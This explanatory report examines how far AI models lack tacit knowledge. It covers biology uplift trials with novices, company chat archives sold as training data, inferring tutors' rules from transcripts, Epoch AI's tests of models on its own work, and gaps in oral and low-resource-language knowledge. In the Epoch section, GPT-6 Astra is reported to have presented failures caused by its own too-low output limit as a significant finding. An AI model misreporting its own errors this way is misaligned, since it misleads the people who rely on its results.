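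With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from models. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the internet group's 6.6% completion rate to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%.

After seeing how low the completion rates were, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that combined all five tasks. They estimate that models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not triple a novice's chances, but it is poor evidence that they had no effect.

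### What a written test of practical knowledge measures

The same generation of models looked much stronger on written tests. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and took part in the trial.

Novices with models also do well on such tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people who had no biology training on eight benchmarks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds did longer tasks that required programming. Participants with models did better than those with only the internet, and better than experts on three of the four benchmarks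 that had expert scores.

They were about four times as accurate as the internet-only group, but *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, points out that accuracy rose from 5% to 17%. On a very hard test, someone can beat an expert and still get most of the answers wrong.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a task closer to laboratory work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible laboratory instructions as people with only the internet. AISI had checked its scoring by trying some model-written instructions in a real laboratory. This is good evidence that models help novices write a plan, but the novices did not have to carry it out.

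A written troubleshooting question leaves out much of the work of troubleshooting. Before a model sees the question, an expert has noticed that something went wrong, decided which details matter and described them in the correct terms. The test measures whether the model can work out the cause from a good description. A novice at the bench has to notice that the cells look unhealthy, but may not know what healthy ones look like. She then has to describe the problem, judge whether the model's answer makes sense, and carry out the remedy without spoiling the sample.

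Pictures could make some of this easier. AISI found that models overtook experts in mid-2025 on questions that combined text with the kind of images a novice might send from a laboratory. But the questions came with the images, so they couldn't measure whether a novice would think to take one. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image.

Newer tests use less tidy evidence. Earlier tests often rely on charts and images that scientists selected for publication, so they may miss the ambiguity of daily work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in November 2026 for this reason. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) used real laboratory records that models were unlikely to recall from the open internet. It gave models the evidence that a laboratory had at some point in a project and asked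 what the laboratory should do next. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed, so they resembled Ryle's chess player, who can recite every maxim but can't tell which one fits the position. The test has only 20 tasks, and Reilly and colleagues based the scoring criteria on what each laboratory decided, so an equally sensible alternative could lose marks.

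### The Los Alamos pilot

Before the Active Site results came out, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

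The task took three days, and everyone who failed could try again. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it finished. After two attempts, four people with the model and three without it had finished. Chemical analysis then confirmed the protein in samples from three people with the model and two without it.

Differences this small provide almost no evidence about whether the model helped. If it had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one on the first attempt about 26% of the time, and one at least as large as the final gap about half the time. With five people in each group, only a gap of four or more could have reached the usual standard of significance. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and argue that it is mainly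 useful for observing how people use a model.

In an earlier version of the set-up, volunteers talked to a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. How to operate the particular machine on a particular bench is a local detail that may be missing from a model's training data. The mistake confused volunteers, but they needed no training to detect it because they could look at the machine. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1, although participants then complained that its answers were too long.

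### Was tacit knowledge the barrier?

Some evidence from the Active Site trial fits the explanation that the models supplied the written knowledge and the novices lacked the tacit kind. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey sterile technique, or the look of healthy cells, better than text does. If so, some of what written instructions leave out is already on the web, in videos.

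The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. More than half of the internet group completed the cell task without a mentor, although experts had expected it to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from one. It was also the task where models appeared to help most. Models gave no advantage in assembling DNA, even though that task began with a problem that people could solve entirely on a computer. If missing hand skills were the main obstacle, models would more likely have helped with DNA assembly than with the cell task. The comparison is only rough, because the tasks opened at different times and participants chose which to work on.

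In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, looked more closely at the DNA task in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks of the group with models. Participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and choose a way of joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so it looked as though the other 44 had failed at the lab work.

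Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Their recount of the 77 participants comes to this:

| Outcome of the DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces or the wrong method | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. That rate might not hold for the others, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, the recount removes most of the apparent evidence that hand skill was a barrier in this task. Many participants failed because their plans could not have worked, and in the transcripts, models frequently gave them incorrect advice.

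The models' errors explain why they gave no advantage on the DNA task, but they don't fully explain why people found it hard. The internet group had no models to mislead it and did about equally well, at 18%.

The knowledge that these participants lacked was explicit and available online. The researchers had given them the sequences of all the pieces, and textbooks explain the rules for joining DNA. The participants struggled to apply those rules to the case at hand, and a novice who can't do that also can't tell when a model has done it wrong. Nothing on the bench showed them that the advice was wrong, as a machine without a red button did. They could send finished DNA away for sequencing and get the result within a day, but it might show that they had built the wrong thing without showing why.

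### Poor use and too little time

The novices may also have used the models badly. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training before the trial, and the group with models averaged 23 prompts a day, but individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' written tests, models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices' answers were missing some of what the models could have supplied. Rodriguez and colleagues add that the models of 2025 handled poorly written prompts much less well than newer models do.

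However, using a model more did not clearly help. In the cell task, the only one with enough successes to analyse, neither the amount of use nor the number of images uploaded predicted success. AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices who interacted more with a model during an experiment were more likely to succeed. But it has not given figures, and the reason may be that persistent people both ask more questions and do better work. Between the second and eighth weeks, Active Site participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

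More time would probably have raised the completion rates, because participants had at most 156 hours and could not study the subject between sessions. The group with models was ahead on intermediate steps, and that lead might eventually have turned into completed tasks. But it might not have, since in the DNA task that group was ahead at every step except the last.

Hong and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Written tests may overestimate how useful models are to untrained people, and their own trial may underestimate what more practised users could achieve. METR concludes from the trial that the risk from AI in biology in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, but warns against treating one trial as conclusive.

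The critics mainly object to treating tacit knowledge as a safeguard against misuse. SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that inexperience is a weak safeguard because misuse may not require more than basic laboratory skills. The cell task partly supports this, since novices learned a supposedly tacit skill in a few weeks. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks, even with equipment and materials provided.

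Their argument also shows how loosely people use the term. It can cover a steady hand, an eye for unhealthy cells, or the small decisions that, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), never appear in a paper's methods section. A scientist could write down many of those decisions for a model to learn, as laser builders eventually did with the position of the capacitor, but a steady hand takes practice.

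The Active Site trial could not separate these possibilities because it varied only access to models. Nobody in either group had a mentor. Two more groups would help, one with a correct written plan and another with the same plan and a technician to demonstrate each step. The gap between the group with models and the group with only the plan would indicate how much bad advice or poor planning mattered. Any further gain from the technician would measure what written instructions leave out.

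### Would experts gain more?

Another objection is that the trial studied novices, when a model might help experts more. Someone with laboratory training can ask a precise question, reject a bad answer and carry out a good one. Hong and colleagues consider this a possible reason why their results look weaker than reports of trained researchers working successfully with AI.

There is little direct evidence. In 2024 OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped with written biological planning, in a study of 50 experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was higher with the model by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither difference was statistically significant. No one appears to have published a comparable trial of experts in a laboratory. METR expects such trials to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to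 define.

Even if experts clearly did better, the result would not show why. Experts have hands-on skill, but they also know enough from written sources to spot a model's mistakes. To show which mattered more, a trial would have to record the bad advice that experts rejected as well as the tasks they completed.

### Models of 2026

No repeat of the trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, although Active Site has said it intends to run more trials. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, and developers released four new leading models during that time. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check whether cheaper written tests still predict what people can do.

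Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the DNA task. Future trials could therefore find that models help more, at least where a bad plan was the obstacle. Better advice would have been less help to the 17 people who failed despite having a workable plan, unless the models could also detect what those people were doing wrong at the bench.

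## Workplace records and expert judgement

Office work also depends on knowledge that no manual contains. Some of it is in a company's message threads, support tickets and drafts, and in notes on options that managers rejected. Some is habit, such as knowing which customer to phone before sending a formal letter, or when a report is good enough to publish. Staff could put much of this into words if asked, so most of it is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. Training data from the web contains almost none of it.

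### A late invoice

Suppose a small firm makes hospital furniture. A new accounts clerk notices that a hospital group hasn't paid a 70-day-old invoice, although the contract allows only 30 days. She asks a chatbot what to do. It recommends sending a formal reminder, then charging the interest the contract permits, then halting deliveries if the money doesn't arrive within a week. This is standard practice and would be right for most customers.

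It is wrong for this one. Two years ago the sales director agreed by phone that the group could take 90 days to pay, and he told the finance manager in a two-line message, but nobody changed the contract. The finance manager once proposed charging hospitals interest, but her colleagues talked her out of it because the group was about to renew a large order. Around day 80, somebody in accounts usually phones a particular woman in the group's purchasing office because invoices tend to get stuck on her desk, but nobody has written this down.

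If the clerk uploaded the contract, the chatbot would give the same wrong answer with better support. The two-line message would correct that answer if the search software found it, but the software might miss it because the message mentions neither the contract nor the invoice. Even with the message, the chatbot would still have no information about the phone call.

More training on public text would not help either. But a model without this background can ask the clerk whether the customer has a separate arrangement. If it answers without asking, the problem is partly the missing records and partly that the model is guessing when it should say that it lacks the information.

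Some firms already let models read their internal messages. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents work in the company's Slack chats and schedule meetings. By August, interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Hiring managers now put more emphasis on judgement and autonomy, relative to technical expertise, than they did before. This is one company's account of its own staff, and the company sells the agents, but it suggests that giving models access to internal records has not made experienced people's judgement redundant.

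### Messages from closed companies

Developers also want workplace records to train agents to do office work in general, and companies that are shutting down have begun to sell them. Forbes reported the best-known case in April 2026, and beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* excerpts the report. When Shanna Johnson closed cielo24, a transcription and captioning company, she sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and Jira tickets (records of tasks and faults) as training data. The company received "hundreds of thousands of dollars", which helped it settle its bills.

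Johnson was working with SimpleClosure, a startup that handles the paperwork for closing companies. Landymore reports in *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* that SimpleClosure's chief executive told Forbes it had processed nearly 100 such deals in a year and recovered over $1 million for founders. Index.vn, also drawing on the Forbes report, gives the price as $10,000 to $100,000 per startup, so the cielo24 sale was well above the usual range. If the total was close to $1 million, the average deal brought in little more than $10,000.

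Buyers use the records to build simulated workplaces, which the industry calls reinforcement learning gyms. An agent attempts tasks there, and the training procedure reinforces whatever it did when it succeeded. The data company micro1 sells a mock holding company where agents practise financial work and manage complicated calendars. Its founder, Ali Ansari, told Forbes that developers need the "noise" of real workplaces to test models accurately. Landymore cites a report in The Information that Anthropic was considering spending $1 billion on such environments in 2026.

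Models trained on the records sold this way probably learn more about how offices work in general than about any office that still exists. An agent trained on cielo24's archive might learn to search message threads for a side agreement before chasing an invoice, but it would learn nothing about the hospital group's 90 days.

Closed startups are a narrow sample of employers, and few are likely to resemble a hospital, a farm or a family building firm. Landymore asks whether a company that went out of business is the best place to learn how to succeed in one. That seems a smaller limitation, because a failed company's staff may have handled most of their tickets well.

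The privacy objections are more serious. Employees wrote these messages to their colleagues. Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Forbes that the privacy issues were "quite substantial" and that the messages concerned "identifiable people". SimpleClosure removes personally identifiable information before it licenses the data, according to TechSpot, but parts of its sales platform were still in testing in April because it is hard to remove that information reliably. Bobby Samuels runs Protege, a company that vets and sells data to AI developers. He warned that poor anonymisation could let buyers track what individuals did, and that the details might appear in a model's output.

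Deleting names from workplace records may not make them anonymous. In a company of twelve people, a thread about covering for the only employee on maternity leave identifies her to anyone who worked there.

### Professionals paid to recreate their work

When an occupation's records are not for sale, a developer can pay for imitations. Data companies hire professionals to recreate typical assignments, with untidy files and incomplete instructions, and to grade the results. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes one such test for tax work, with 50 simulated environments and 1,789 files.

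In one assignment, a client called Anna, who had moved out of her flat in August 2024, asked whether completing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. The agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a US tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It failed to mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, because an owner must have lived in the property for two of the five years before the sale. A good adviser would have warned her, because sales get delayed.

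An expert who marks an answer down for such an omission records knowledge that advisers normally pass on by correcting junior colleagues. Developers then have access to something that only human checkers knew before.

Developers and their suppliers choose which occupations to cover for commercial reasons. The research firm SemiAnalysis worked with 14 specialised data partners to make 206 tasks for its GDPx benchmark (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). The firm included finance, law and chip design, but left out government and real estate to concentrate on fields where it thought the best models would matter most.

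Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* checked 29 public benchmarks against a standard list of American occupations. The benchmarks covered 924 of the 18,797 tasks on the list, or about 5%. They covered 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor sells expert data, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps. Developers' private training sets may also cover more tasks than public tests do.

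### Inferring experts' rules from their decisions

Paying experts to write down what they know captures only part of it because, as Polanyi observed, people know more than they can tell. In the tutoring study described earlier, Cho and colleagues tried to get around this by having GPT-4o work from what experts did instead of what they said about it.

The material came from 700 text chats between novice tutors and primary-school pupils. Each has the novice's original reply and another that an expert wrote later. In one example, a pupil was asked how many cookies Mike has left if he has four and eats three, and answered ten. The novice replied that this was a good try and awarded a point. The expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

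GPT-4o typically produced an eight-step guide from 320 of these chats. Tutors following it would begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, ask questions that lead the pupil to the mistake, and finish with encouragement. Cho and colleagues compared this guide with a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed from interviews with four expert tutors. They also had GPT-4o write one guide without any chats and a three-step guide from the chats.

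They then recruited 500 people who had never tutored mathematics, gave each of them one of the four guides or none, and kept 456 after excluding those who had not paid attention or followed the instructions. Each person replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below that of experts who replied to the same mistakes.

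| Guidance for novices | Points below experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without the chats | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's three steps, written from the chats | 0.46 |
| Three-step framework from interviews | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's eight steps, written from the chats | −0.09 |

The eight steps brought novices about half a point closer to the experts than the interview framework did. About four-fifths of this gain came from the caring score, where the difference was 0.82 points. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. About 60% of replies from people with the eight steps opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% of those from people with the guide GPT-4o wrote without the chats.

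The guide's form may have mattered as much as its source, because the advantage disappeared when GPT-4o had to fit its advice into three steps. The interview framework is also hard for a beginner to use. Part of it is a list of about ten strategies to choose from, one of which is encouraging the pupil. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the guide written without the chats had nine steps and did no better than the framework.

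Some of what GPT-4o inferred was already public. In a companion test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, following different guides. Replies based on general tips for correcting students, taken from the websites of two American colleges, scored about as well overall as replies based on the steps inferred from the chats. Replies based on the inferred steps scored higher on usefulness, while those based on the tips scored at least as well on care.

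The scoring is another reason for caution. In the companion test, GPT-4o without any guidance scored within 0.05 points of the human experts, so either it was about as good as they were or the scale doesn't measure much of what makes a tutor expert. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their rankings agreed well with the model's for care (a correlation of 0.79) but less well for usefulness (0.54). No pupil read the novices' replies, so we can't tell from the study whether anybody learned more mathematics.

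The title, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, therefore claims more than the results support. One guide produced better-scoring replies than another, but that does not establish that experts think in those eight steps.

### Which tacit knowledge this method reaches

The method needs a written record of both the situation and the decision. It also needs several examples, since the results were weaker and less stable when GPT-4o had only one to three chats. Finally, it needs a capable model, since Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker one, wrote guides that did not improve its replies.

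Where those conditions hold, a model can recover relational knowledge that experts never got round to stating. It may also capture the part of collective knowledge that appears in writing. For example, people learn how to speak to a discouraged eight-year-old by living among others who do it, but some of that knowledge shows in the words they choose. The method can't capture bodily skill, or any judgement that depends on something the record leaves out, such as hesitation in a child's voice.

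Cho and colleagues suggest that companies apply it to customer support chats and logs of client meetings. In the furniture firm, a few years of payment records and emails would show that nobody chases the hospital group before day 80, and a model could turn that into a rule. Without a record of the phone calls, the model could not learn about the desk where the invoices get stuck.

### Epoch AI's test of its own work

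If recorded decisions taught models most of what experienced staff know, the best models should be close to doing those people's jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, tested six models on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November 2026 none of them met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

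Epoch had published an earlier round in October, with 11 tasks ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the share of Epoch's requirements for an employee's work that the model's work met. Epoch could hand over a task if the model scored 100%, but at any lower score a person would have to find and fix the faults.

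They also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt and Epoch now partly automates it. The finding that no model passed any task therefore depends partly on which tasks were kept. It is still informative about those tasks, which make up a large part of the group's work.

### How far missing context explains the failures

Missing context can explain a failure only if the model lacked something that Epoch's staff knew. It does not explain the clearest failure in the October round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, although its own results contained everything it needed to spot the mistake. Anna's tax adviser also had the information it needed, because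 she had given the date she moved out and the rule is public.

The failure in graphic design is harder to interpret. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of its style, but the model still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean and simple one. Finished charts don't show what the designers took out. In the tutoring study, GPT-4o saw a novice's reply next to each expert's, and the comparison may have made the rule easier to infer. If so, a model would learn more from a firm's drafts and rejected versions than from its published work. No one appears to have tested this.

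In the November round, models working on research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A record of what Epoch had already tried might have led to fewer stale ideas, but it would not help a model that prefers its own work even when shown something better.

Most of the failures that Epoch describes look like poor judgement about information the model had. Context may still matter in other settings, because Epoch designed the tasks so that models could gather context for themselves, whereas the clerk's chatbot had only her question. To separate the two causes, a firm could give the same tasks to a model and to a capable new employee, each with and without the firm's messages and drafts. If both failed without these records, the problem would be missing context,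 but if only the model failed with them, the problem would be poor judgement.

### Private work in conversations with chatbots

Firms and researchers may also give private work to a developer without selling it, by typing it into a chatbot. A dispute among mathematicians in September 2026 shows how hard it is to tell afterwards whether this had any effect.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the company launched the effort.

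Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same problem. In a blog post summarising the dispute, the programmer Willison (2026) writes that the pair had spent almost a year on it, using both Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and made a breakthrough on 15 August. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they released a related result on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

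The two sides agree on the order of events. OpenAI started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two famous problems, and later realised that the rumours were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster adds that the pair had been putting all their drafts into Codex throughout the project.

Nobody has established whether those drafts influenced OpenAI's model. Buckmaster asked the company whether the model had trained on the sessions or had access to them. He was told that it did not look up user data, but he got no answer about training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as writing "I do not know whether our data was used" and says he wrote that he was not accusing anyone.

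OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It also wrote that de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. A day later it told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training.

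The two statements could both be true, even though the later one sounds like a retraction. The later statement covers only two months, a period that includes the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of a project that lasted almost a year, and it mentions only Buckmaster's prompts. Outsiders can't check either statement because the records belong to OpenAI.

The proofs don't show whether the model had seen private drafts. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's solution to the full problem used a method similar to the pair's, while its solution to the Euler problem used a very different one, according to the company. But the shared method came from earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so a model could have arrived at it without the drafts.

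Buckmaster alleges that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI pressed to have Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor. Bubeck denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work and has apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

OpenAI certainly did hear the rumour that somebody had succeeded, which was private information it could learn without access to anyone's files. The rumour was enough for the company to spend millions of dollars on computing. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. The knowledge that a problem can be solved is often a large part of what a research group or a firm has to protect.

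Conversations can also reveal caveats and failed approaches. Hook observes that articles citing paywalled research pass on its results but tend to omit both, whereas a year of chats with a coding agent would be full of them. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI says that by default it does not train on what business customers type, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. If the clerk at the furniture firm pasted the sales director's message into her personal account, the 90-day agreement could end up in a model's training data without anyone at the firm having decided to share it.

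## Oral knowledge and languages with little written text

Where people teach mainly by speaking, a few elders may be the only ones who remember what earlier generations learned. In 2021 the biologists Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte studied one such body of knowledge, the medicinal uses of plants. They found that more than 75% of 12,495 uses recorded in North America, north-west Amazonia and New Guinea were known in only one language.

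The two biologists used earlier researchers' records, which covered 3,597 species and 236 Indigenous languages, according to the University of Zurich's *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge*. Popular Science's *Indigenous languages hold the keys to medicinal forest libraries* explains that they sorted the medicinal uses into 20 broad categories, such as digestion or poisoning, and called a use unique if the records linked it to only one language.

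The broad categories make the 75% a conservative estimate. Pesquisa FAPESP's *A neglected threat to ethnobotany* points out that a use counts as shared if speakers of two languages take the same plant for different stomach complaints. Patchy recording inflates the figure, because a use looks unique if a botanist asked about it in one valley and nobody asked in the next. Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte (2026, *The forest of knowledge under global change*) gathered 90,536 reports of Amazonian plant uses of all kinds from 700 publications. They found 74% of uses in only one culture, but five cultures supplied 47% of the reports, and half of Amazonia's Indigenous groups did not appear.

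Researchers had already recorded all of these uses, so the 75% measures how narrowly the knowledge is spread, not how much is missing from the web. The Amazonian data are now free online. A model that searched them could learn that a people treats fever with a certain plant, but perhaps not when to harvest the plant or how to prepare it. Nokwanda Makunga, a plant biologist in South Africa, told Popular Science that such details are easily lost.

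Of the medicinal uses of plants known in only one language, over 86% in North America and Amazonia, and 31% in New Guinea, are known in threatened languages. Some peoples have kept their practices after changing languages, but knowledge can also disappear before the language does. *Nine Centuries, Seven Words* (2026) found that people in villages in southern Italy stopped gathering plants, then forgot the procedures, and remembered the names longest. A recorded word list may therefore be poor evidence of what anybody still knows how to do.

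### Do models narrow what people know?

Dennison, a Cornell researcher, argues in an Aeon essay on missing knowledge that language models make common ideas more common. The training text is already uneven. English makes up 44% of Common Crawl, while Tamil, with more than 86 million speakers, makes up 0.04%. Models then increase the imbalance. If 60% of the text about favourite foods names pizza, 30% pasta and 10% biryani, a model will name pizza more than 60% of the time. Its answers go onto the web and become training text for the next model.

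Dennison attributes the exaggeration to training models to predict the next word, but that can't be the whole cause. A model that predicts well gives pizza a probability of 60%, so sampling from its probabilities would reproduce the original mix. The exaggeration has to come from later steps, such as post-training or a setting that favours likely words. One such setting squares each probability and rescales the results, which gives pizza 78%, pasta 20% and biryani 2%. If a second model were trained only on those answers and used the same setting, biryani would fall below 0.1%.

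Real developers don't discard all their older text, so this is an extreme case. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* argues that training on model output would do the most harm to communities with little text, but it is a position paper with no experiments.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested whether models' answers are in fact becoming narrower. They put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, then split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. Their measure of diversity is

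*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of claims in group *i*. If every group is equally common, *D* is the number of groups. For the three foods it is about 2.5 in the original text and 1.8 after squaring.

Diversity rose over time in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, which counts against the idea that models are already collapsing towards a few common claims. Every model was still less diverse than the top 40 Google results, which averaged 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. Giving models search results raised their diversity.

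The measure of variety counts false claims as well as true ones, so some of the variety may be error, including in smaller models, which scored higher than larger ones. Wright and colleagues chose topics that English Wikipedia covers reasonably well, so the study provides little evidence about oral knowledge. It does show a tilt towards English. For five of eight countries, models' claims about national topics matched English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language edition, and the reverse happened for none.

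Models may also narrow what people write themselves. *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues that gave Indian and American participants the same AI writing suggestions. The similarity between the two groups' texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54, almost entirely because the Indian participants' writing moved towards American style. This result supports one link in Dennison's loop, but nobody seems to have traced the whole loop from a model's answers, through the web, to a loss of knowledge in a later model.

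### Current models and local knowledge

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test, with more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from school, professional and licensing exams. It separates well-documented facts about a region, such as major historical events, from local knowledge that appears mainly in sources from the region, such as folk practices or the names of traditional instruments. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25%.

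| Model | Well-documented regional facts, local language | Local knowledge, local language | Local knowledge, English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.4 | 62.5 | 55.7 |

On average, these models scored 14.5 points lower on local knowledge. They did better when asked in the local language than in English, so poor command of the language can't be the main reason for the gap. Part of this advantage may come from GPT-5.5's translations, which could make a local term less precise. GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions into types, and people who labelled a sample agreed with it 76% of the time.

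Exam questions draw on material that someone has written down and taught, so the lower scores probably reflect facts that are rare in the training text more than facts that were never available. Exams can't cover practices that have never reached a syllabus, and models presumably do worse on those.

Language is a bigger obstacle where there is less text. *BYOL* (2026) tested models on general-knowledge questions in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Arctic Canada. Accuracy was over 50% lower than in English, and translating the questions into English first recovered 11.5% for GPT-5. The models had much of the knowledge but could not use it when questioned in Inuktitut.

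The best models have largely overcome this problem in Kiswahili, at least for what a primary-school teacher needs to know about the language. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and Andrews, 2026) found that these models scored above 90% in both Kiswahili and English. Schools without a reliable internet connection would need models small enough to run on a phone or tablet, and those averaged 47% in English and 24% in Kiswahili.

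### No answer, an imported answer or an invented one

A model that lacks information about a tradition can fail to answer questions about it, substitute a tradition from a better-documented culture, or make one up. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) observed all three failures in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* They worked with Igbo speakers in southern Nigeria to write 296 questions about subjects such as funerals, kinship and proverbs, and asked each one both as multiple choice and as a request for a short explanation.

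When prompted in Igbo, two small Llama models produced mostly broken or endlessly repeated text. A user who gets this can at least tell that the model has failed and ask somebody else, although a plain "I don't know" would be more useful.

Imported answers are harder to notice. One Igbo proverb means that people share resources first through the extended family and then within the nuclear one. A wrong option in the test replaced this with equal portions for each individual, a familiar idea unrelated to the proverb. Models usually avoided such options. On the 59 questions where both the chosen option and the explanation were graded, GPT-4o mini chose correctly 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 97.2% and 26.0%. The wrong options may have been easy to rule out without knowing the custom.

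A single Igbo linguist graded all the explanations and labelled 93% of those written in English as mainly hallucination. A second grader might have been more lenient, and the models were mostly old or small. An automated judge agreed closely with the linguist on language quality but poorly on whether the cultural content was right, so using one model to check another would have missed many of these errors.

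*TreeProbe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models answer questions about Tibetan medicine with ideas from other medical traditions. Tibetan medicine has a classical written text, the *Four Tantras*, but a model's training data contains far more about biomedicine and Chinese medicine. Each multiple-choice question offered the right Tibetan answer, a wrong Tibetan answer, one from Chinese medicine and one from biomedicine. Without a worked example, scores ranged from 40.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 60.6% for Qwen3.5.

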